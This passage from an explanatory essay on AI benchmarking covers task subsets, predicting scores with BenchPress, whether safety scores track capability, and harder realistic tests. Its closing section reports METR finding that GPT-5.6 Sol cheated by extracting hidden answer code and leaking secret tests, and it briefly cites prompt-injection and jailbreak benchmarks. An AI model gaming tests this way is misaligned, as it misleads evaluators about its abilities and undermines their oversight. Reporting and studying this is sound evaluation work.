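Here *s* is the share solved, *n* is the number of items run and *N* is the number in the benchmark. A regression predicts the new model's result on each item from the old models' results, and *u* and *t* are the average predictions for the untested and tested items. Suppose a model solves 70% of a sample of 100 from a benchmark of 1,000. If the average prediction is 62% for the untested items and 60% for the tested ones, the sample was slightly harder than the rest, and the estimate becomes 70 + 0.9 × 2 = 71.8%. Both predictions may be far too low for a strong model, but most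 of that error cancels in the subtraction. The gain is modest, and an uncorrected random sample of 100 items was more accurate on stronger models than a corrected sample of 50.

The information formula shows why an old subset of tasks becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose a new model's odds of solving each task are 20 times those of a typical earlier agent. The table gives each task's information as a share of the maximum.

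| Agents that solved the task before | Information before | New model's chance | Information now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 29% | 82% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 86% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 18% |
| 90% | 36% | 99.4% | 2% |

The 30–70% rule would have kept the task that half of the earlier agents solved and dropped the two hard tasks that are now the most useful. In the earlier example with agents A and B, a new agent that solved 30 of the middle tasks and 10 of the hard ones would score 80% on the full set of tasks, ten points above A, but would tie with A on the middle tasks alone. A jump of this size is plausible, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose.

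In their reply, Bowyer and colleagues, who also looked at stronger models, agree that the corrected type of method is best for them. They warn against using their own subsets for models much better or worse than those used to select the subsets, because such a model may pass or fail every item. But they argue that many evaluations involve similar models, such as successive versions of one model during training. *BayesAME* (2026) has since used a stricter form of the test, in which the ten best models are the targets and the next 20% are left out to create a gap.

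Ndzomga's results look more encouraging, but they concern rankings, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured errors in scores. On Terminal-Bench, 51 agents joined the original 50 over three and a half months, and the 30–70% rule ranked them with a correlation of 0.975. Ndzomga also reselected the tasks at each step, using full results from every earlier agent. An evaluator trying to save money would have run those agents only on the subset and would have no new results for the dropped tasks.

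Ndzomga notes that a large jump in ability can make a subset obsolete and recommends a full run when that happens. Evaluators could also include some very hard tasks in every subset. These tasks add cost without improving the current ranking, because today's agents will fail most of them, but a sudden run of successes would show that the subset needs replacing. An adaptive test can move to harder tasks automatically if earlier agents solved those tasks often enough for evaluators to estimate their difficulty.

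### Which decisions a subset can support

A subset of tasks works well for routine testing. A developer who tests an agent every day can use a subset to choose between two prompts, spot a large drop in performance or rank agents that differ by several points. On the six leaderboard benchmarks where Ndzomga's rule could be applied, it would save about $447 of the roughly $720 it costs to test one agent at median prices, if costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks. But the evaluator must first run perhaps five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and about fifteen for a stable choice of tasks, so the saving is small if few agents will be tested. Someone must also rerun the full benchmark from time to time. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75, but that threshold is too loose for anyone who needs to separate the top agents.

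A smaller version of a saturated benchmark can't make it useful again, because the models will still tie. But it costs less to run, and it may be enough to confirm that the benchmark is ready to be retired.

A subset of tasks is poorly suited to deciding whether an agent meets an exact threshold. Suppose a company releases an agent only if it scores at least 80% on She and Lin's benchmark, and its full score would be 80.5%. Their best method estimates the full score from 200 questions with an average error of 1.03 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate will fall below 80% about 35% of the time, and the company will wrongly hold back the agent. It would wrongly release an agent with a full score of 79.5% equally often. She and Lin didn't test decisions of this kind, or how often a subset would miss a fault introduced by an update. A company could use the subset for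 clear cases and run the full benchmark when the estimate is within a few points of the threshold.

Rare failures are even harder to catch with fewer tasks. If an agent does something harmful on five of the 519 questions, a random sample of 100 has a 34% chance of including none of them. With 200 questions, the chance is still 9%. Choosing the most informative tasks can make this worse, because the tasks that almost every agent completes safely are among the first dropped, and those are where a failure would be most surprising. Stopping runs early creates a similar gap, because evaluators don't see what the agent would have done in the remaining steps. An evaluator looking for rare and serious failures needs more runs and has to watch them to the end.

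## The case for predicting scores instead of running whole benchmarks

Running fewer tasks makes each benchmark cheaper, but developers run many benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) count 40 language results in Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 and 43 results in Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2.5. They propose running a few benchmarks and predicting the rest. This could work if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others.

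### Why benchmark scores move together

Amin compared the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Even though the first tests programming and the second tests science, the correlation was 0.72, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A prediction from a single benchmark is still imprecise. By Amin's formula, a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should score about 87% on GPQA Diamond, but the 95% range extends 16 points either way, past the maximum score of 100%.

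Predictions improve when a few unobserved causes, which statisticians call factors, each raise or lower many scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single factor, general capability, dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure this overlap with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

( *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … )² / ( *λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … )

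Each *λ* is the amount of variation among models in one independent direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and it rises as the variation spreads across more directions. For two benchmarks whose scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + *r*²). The result is therefore 2 for two uncorrelated benchmarks and 1.04 for two with a correlation of 0.96.

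Sha and Zhao calculate an effective dimensionality of 1.7 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so an average over the leaderboard counts almost the same thing twice. Even with such a low dimensionality, a single number doesn't describe every model well. The model with the best average score ranked 441st on MATH, another of the six.

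The overlap also depends on which models are in the data. Scores on MATH and on a reasoning test called MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models tend to do better on both tests. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality between 2.86 and 4.80 for groups of frontier models. These groups took different benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 1.7, but the number should be higher among models of similar strength, because general ability explains less of the difference between them.

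### How BenchPress fills in a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research built BenchPress, a program that predicts benchmark scores. They collected the scores in the official documents of a few recent models, added every other model those documents mentioned, and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They also searched public leaderboards. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. The resulting table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score.

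BenchPress fills in the empty cells in four steps.

1. Convert each percentage score *s* to log-odds, ln( *s* / (100 − *s*) ). A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the model's failures, adds 0.70. When BenchPress converts its predictions back, they can't exceed 100%.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
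3. Predict each missing value as the model's average + the benchmark's average − the overall average + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂. The two *u* values belong to the model and the two *v* values to the benchmark.
4. Reverse the first two steps to get a percentage.

BenchPress starts with random *u* and *v* values. It holds the benchmarks' values fixed while it finds the best values for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats this many times. A penalty on large values helps keep it from fitting noise in the data.

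A small invented table shows why the correction helps. Model D has taken only two of the four tests.

| Model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| B | 82% | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| C | 62% | 38% | 82% | 62% |
| D | 92% | ? | 82% | ? |

In log-odds, D is 2.5 above A on the first maths test and 1.5 above it on the first coding test, so its average lead is 2. A's log-odds on each of the second tests are −1. Adding 2 gives 1, or 73%, for both of D's missing scores. But D's lead is half a unit above its overall average in maths and half a unit below it in coding, and B shows the same pattern across all four tests. Adjusting for this pattern changes the predictions to 82% for Maths 2 and 62% for Coding 2. BenchPress allows for two such corrections and infers which benchmarks belong together from the scores, without using subject labels.

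Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because, with a similar method, adding more made predictions of hidden scores worse. They also found that two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. That evidence is weaker because those parts are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and five factors can exactly reproduce the differences among any six models.

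In an analysis of the completed table, the first factor matched general capability, and scores on every benchmark rose with it. The second factor separated long-context and coding benchmarks from web-search and competition-mathematics ones.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. They then tested two settings closer to practical use. In the first, BenchPress predicted a model's other scores from its scores on five chosen benchmarks. In the second, it predicted a new model's scores using only a few of that model's own scores and the scores of models released earlier.

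| What is known about the model | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| A random half of its published scores | 4.63 |
| Five chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
| Five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
| One score, for a new model | 9.20 |
| Five scores, for a new model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores, for a new model | 2.57 |

The five chosen benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the first version of ARC-AGI. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked them using the same table they used to measure the error, so the set might predict later models' scores less accurately.

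All the figures except the first are also lower than the typical error of a real prediction, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. The effect is modest with five known scores, since the typical new model in the test had 34 scores, but it can be large with ten. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, and its reported median error was 0.5 points. If ten of the 21 errors are zero by definition, the median is the smallest of the other 11, so 0.5 points is the error of the best real prediction.

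The general result holds on other data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error on hidden scores was 4.4 points. On tables built from two independent collections of scores, it was about 2.9 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from five similar models' results. Its median error was 3.5 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned about the models in training or memorised some published scores. BenchPress, which uses no names, is about as accurate as GPT-5.5 without them and is cheaper.

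Predicted scores can often be used to rank two models correctly. When the true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ordered the pair correctly 92.1% of the time. The share was 88.0% for pairs at least two points apart and 83.8% with no minimum gap. BenchPress seems to have ordered pairs less than five points apart correctly only about 56% of the time, little better than chance. That figure is calculated from the shares above and the numbers of pairs, and it is rough because the published shares are medians across benchmarks.

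### When to trust a prediction

A user deciding whether to skip a benchmark needs to know how reliable the individual prediction is. BenchPress uses a small neural network to give each prediction a risk score, based on how much a dozen or so other prediction methods disagree about the score and how much relevant data the table holds. This second factor includes the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, and whether a closely related benchmark exists. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk, and 3.1 points for the 60% with the lowest risk.

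BenchPress also turns the risk score into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true score a stated share of the time. It sets the interval's width by comparing the errors of earlier predictions with their risk scores. For example, if 90% of earlier errors were no more than three times their risk score, a new prediction with a risk score of 4.5 would get a 90% interval extending 13.5 points on either side.

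The published 90% intervals are 27 points wide, and the 80% intervals are 19.6 points wide. For a predicted score of 80%, the 90% interval would run from 66.5% to 93.5%. The median error is 4.6 points, but the largest errors are much larger, so the median makes a single prediction sound more precise than it usually is.

A wide interval may be enough for some decisions. If a buyer needs a model that scores at least 60%, an interval from 66.5% to 93.5% leaves little reason to run the test. If the buyer needs at least 75%, the interval includes both passing and failing scores, so the buyer should run the test.

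### Why a predictable benchmark can still be necessary

Predictions are least useful for comparing the leading models, which is what many leaderboard readers want to do. BenchPress's median error is more than three times the 1.3 points that separated the top five coding models on SWE-bench Verified in Amin's data. The total score from a real run wouldn't settle such a close ranking either, but the run would provide results on each item, which help a developer find out what went wrong.

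Part of BenchPress's error comes from variation in the published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a score can change by one to three points when someone repeats a run, and by more than five with different testing software. No method could predict such changes from other scores, which makes the 4.6-point error more impressive. The variation also means that BenchPress predicts a typical published score, which may differ from the result of a careful test.

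Selective reporting is a harder problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can check BenchPress only against published scores, so its accuracy on the other 76.7% of the table is unknown. If developers tend to withhold results that are unusually low for a strong model, BenchPress will predict those scores too high, and no hidden-score test will detect the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented and that developers' own figures may be optimistic.

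People also often run a test to find surprising results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond than its programming score implied, according to Amin. Someone buying a model for scientific work would care about that weakness, and a prediction based on the usual pattern could miss it. Predictions can still help evaluators spot surprises after they run the test. A score far above the prediction interval is a reason to look for leaked answers, and a score far below it may indicate a fault in the scaffold.

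The method also depends on other people continuing to run benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave BenchPress a benchmark's scores for varying numbers of models. As the number rose from 5 to 20, the median error fell from 5.8 points to 4.7 and the 80% interval narrowed from 32 points to 23. Predictions for new models were also better when the table included fairly recent ones. A developer who predicts a score saves money but adds nothing to the shared data. If most developers did the same, the table would age and everyone's predictions would get worse. BenchPress also can't predict scores on a new benchmark until several models have been run on it.

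Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't argue for abolishing predictable benchmarks, despite their paper's title. They write that their analysis identifies scores that can currently be inferred from other scores, "not benchmarks whose existence is unnecessary." They add that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, whether it has seen the test data and how it handles new kinds of data. Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve. The paper's method is therefore better suited to choosing which tests to run on the next model than to choosing which benchmarks to retire.

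### What correlation means for safety benchmarks

A close link to general capability raises a further problem for safety benchmarks, because a higher score may not show that developers have made models any safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found such a link in about half of the safety benchmarks it examined. Scores for truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of attacks rose closely with capability. Scores for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a weaker link. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons.

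Those results concern models from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies have found safety scores that depend much less on capability:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take dangerous actions. The correlation between safety and a widely used rating of general quality was only about 0.10.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, rates 15 models for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.
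- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that an agent's resistance to hidden malicious instructions depended more on its model family and training than on its capability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise finds that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between developers and types of request. In BenchPress's table, the benchmark with the weakest link to any other is a set of safety tests. Its highest correlation is 0.62, with a programming benchmark, whereas the typical benchmark's highest correlation with another is 0.97.

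A safety score that correlates only weakly with capability may still be useless, because a random number would also correlate weakly. Better evidence would be that two separate safety tests still agree after controlling for capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for such agreement in up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and examined three safety benchmarks in detail. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions, InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent will complete.

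Wang and colleagues compared these scores with three other outcomes. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that capability explained, and correlated what was left. In the table, a positive number means models with higher scores did better or behaved more safely.

| Score | Success at ordinary tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
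| Capability alone | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Capability predicted success at ordinary tasks fairly well, but it did not predict either safety outcome well. The −0.44 correlation, which might suggest that more capable models are more likely to resort to blackmail, shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models. The clearest result is the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Capability, at least as MMLU and GPQA measure it, can't account for that correlation.

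Individual models show the same thing. Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro had reported GPQA scores between 44.0% and 46.9%, but their AgentHarm safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.24, 0.78 and 0.75. Anyone predicting safety from GPQA alone would have expected the three to be about equally safe.

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect how strongly its results correlate with capability. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also easy to game. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested.

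Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure in the table, suggesting a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

AgentHarm's result has limits too. The benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The highest score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, so adjusting for them doesn't fully remove differences in skill with tools. Some agreement between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is also to be expected, because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. When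 Wang and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the 95% range for the correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97, which is too wide for a developer to infer the result of one test from the other.

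## The case for harder and more realistic tests

Running only a subset of a test or predicting its scores makes it cheaper, but neither can measure abilities that the full test misses. Some evaluators would rather spend more on each test and use tasks that are harder, longer or closer to real work. They argue that the old formats are too easy for the best models. They also doubt that scores on cheap tests predict what happens when people use AI in a laboratory, an office or a software project.

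### Four features to give up

In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the classic reasoning benchmark is obsolete because it combines four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and a subject in which human experts still beat AI. A new benchmark has to give up at least one of them.

In the newsletter's example of a task that isn't text-only, Epoch AI's team labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and laid them out. They then gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked at which step each part was first needed. The best systems scored about 40%. People can probably do the task in well under half an hour, although the team checked this only lightly.

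For longer tasks, the newsletter suggests having a model play a series of games, because people get good at a game by playing it many times. Card games such as Magic: the Gathering require strategy but little vision. Another candidate is a very long programming project, such as writing a C compiler that works as well and as efficiently as commonly used ones. Long tests don't necessarily stay hard, however. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very long input, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier scores had been below 40%.

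Tests that are hard to grade need judges, and some fields already have them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants' work. The newsletter proposes similar tests in which an AI system tries to publish a law review article, win a short-story contest or win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference.

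The last option is to set tasks that go beyond human ability, such as unsolved problems or optimisation tasks with no maximum score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs, so evaluators can keep using it after AI overtakes human programmers.

The newsletter concedes that such benchmarks take more time and money, but how much more depends on which feature the designer gives up. It suggests that one person can still make an interesting visual benchmark in a week. Benchmarks that rely on judges or unsolved problems take much more time and money.

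### Professional work and expert judges

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and experts judge the models' work, which makes grading harder. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts and that scores were rising roughly linearly over time. Scores also rose when the models had more reasoning effort, more context or a better scaffold.

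OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and an automated grading service. With the service, other researchers don't have to hire experts to grade every new model, but its grades are useful only if they agree with the experts'.

The 220 tasks are enough to estimate a model's overall score, but not its score in a single occupation, which is what most buyers need. If a model does acceptable work on half of the tasks, the standard error of its overall score is about 3.4 percentage points. For a buyer who cares only about accounting, for example, the standard error rises to 22 points, because each occupation has an average of five tasks.

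OpenAI has since moved on to tests with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2, an internal test based on projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check that figure because the test is internal.

On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, OpenAI claims that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. The scores are hard to compare, even though the leaderboard is public, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113. The leaderboard excluded the nine tasks on which Fable's run had used a fallback model.

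OpenAI had ordinary users write the tasks and grading rubrics for a benchmark of everyday tasks. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed about 4,000 people, and a group of about 100 then wrote the tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and the rubrics. Users had to show they knew what a right answer looked like. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80% nine months later. At that rate, a realistic test can become too easy as quickly as an academic one.

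### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on problems that humans haven't solved either, but whose solutions are still easy to grade. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. Adamczewski and Bloom chose unsolved problems partly because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found. Solving one also shows directly that AI can advance a research field.

Answers to unsolved problems are hard to mark because there is no answer key. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, use problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most open problems require a proof instead, so this format excludes them. Some of the objects may also not exist, which Epoch AI estimates is the case for 10% to 40% of its Open Problems. In July 2026, it removed two problems because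 their checking programs could miss correct solutions.

A project called First Proof uses human referees to grade proofs written by AI systems. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, with two or three referees per submission, and gave at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The referees also considered novelty and exposition, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof. Their verdicts are more detailed than a program's, but they are subjective, and the organisers must repeat the process for every new system.

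Adamczewski and Bloom avoid both difficulties by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. A checking program recompiles each submission in isolation and accepts only those that prove or disprove exactly the stated problem from standard axioms. This makes cheating difficult but adds work for the model, which could find a correct argument and still fail the test without managing to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit distance problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that was missing from Lean's library.

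Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. The selection reflects his taste, and the items overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Another three are rival answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving one would disprove the other two and could settle 3 of the 68 items at once, more than Astra's total score.

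Astra's 3% also depends on the budget, which was $300 and 72 hours per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further Astra attempts with larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Including the original run, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
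| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra had solved problems 74 and 126 in the official run. Every solution to the other three cost more than the official limit of $300 per problem. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the official run. The 3% score therefore measures what Astra can do with one scaffold and $300 per problem.

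The official run had so few successes that it is also weak evidence about the other four models, which scored zero. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of Astra's two problems would miss both 25% of the time. Astra's result is more convincing because it solved those two problems in every repeated attempt.

The benchmark is already becoming less useful. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, two months after the launch, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Models that may have seen those solutions in training can be compared only on the other 51. The test gets harder as it shrinks because only unsolved problems remain, so a later model could be much better than Astra and still score zero.

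A benchmark like FrontierMath: Open Problems can be worth its cost even when it ranks models badly, because each solved problem is also a research result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that models get four runs at each problem, and that Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian plans to write up the solution for publication.

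### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

A hard test can still predict outcomes poorly. In biology, governments and AI companies worry that AI could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. Language models already outscore experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench consist of questions and short tasks on a computer, so they don't test the manual skill that laboratory work also requires.

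*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models' knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no written protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory. A random group of 77 could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the web. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

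The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed all three.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large drop in the completion rate or more than a doubling.

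Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would have required more than 600 participants, according to a standard sample-size formula.

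Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the web group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

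The trial neither confirms nor refutes large uplift. Its interval for a typical task includes both no effect and a doubling, and makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for the models that Hong and colleagues tested. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They greatly overestimated how many people would finish, but they could still be right about the size of the effect, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval.

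The trial shows that strong scores on biology questions don't guarantee a large benefit for novices. Experts write those questions in technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Some participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, although people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

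The trial only partly tests predictive validity. It can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help novices more, because participants could switch between models and nearly all the models came from one short period. A direct test would randomly assign novices to models with clearly different scores and check whether those using the higher-scoring model succeeded more often.

The result is weaker evidence about current models because the study used older ones. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Later models score far higher on puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI-2. That doesn't prove they give better laboratory help, but the upper limit of 2.62 may not hold for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because tools and users' skills are improving too.

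### Software benchmarks and working developers

METR's 2025 study found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI models from early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Yet the same models could already complete substantial programming tasks by themselves. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR credited OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with tasks that take a person 40 minutes.

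One likely reason for the difference is context. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are self-contained to make them fair to both AI agents and the people it hires for comparison. The task times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. A developer who already knows the code has less to gain from an assistant that is unfamiliar with it.

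Grading can also make a test less realistic. METR scores its benchmark tasks automatically, for example by running a set of tests on the agent's code. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole. Code can pass every test and still be work that a project's maintainers would reject.

Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two that topped its index of general capability in late 2026. This is direct evidence about one small research organisation, whose work may not resemble that of a bank or a hospital.

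According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and nobody timed the same work without AI.

The 12-fold estimate and the 19% slowdown can both be right, because they concern different people and models more than a year apart. The slowdown is better evidence about the effect of AI at the time, since random assignment can separate that effect from the effect of who chooses to use AI. But it is weak evidence about current models. Neither figure shows how much today's public models speed up an ordinary developer, though a new randomised trial could.

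### The limits of METR's time-horizon suite

METR's benchmark was once a harder and more realistic replacement for short programming tests. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert takes to do it. METR has an agent attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

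The curve is reliable only if the suite includes enough tasks the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

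The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy," and points out that it was unclear from this estimate whether progress had really accelerated or the estimate was high by chance.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule mattered even more. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

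| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work. Each rule for scoring attempts that involved cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure means assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for the exploit. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

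METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR needed this cheaper evidence because the results of the expensive test had become too uncertain to use alone.

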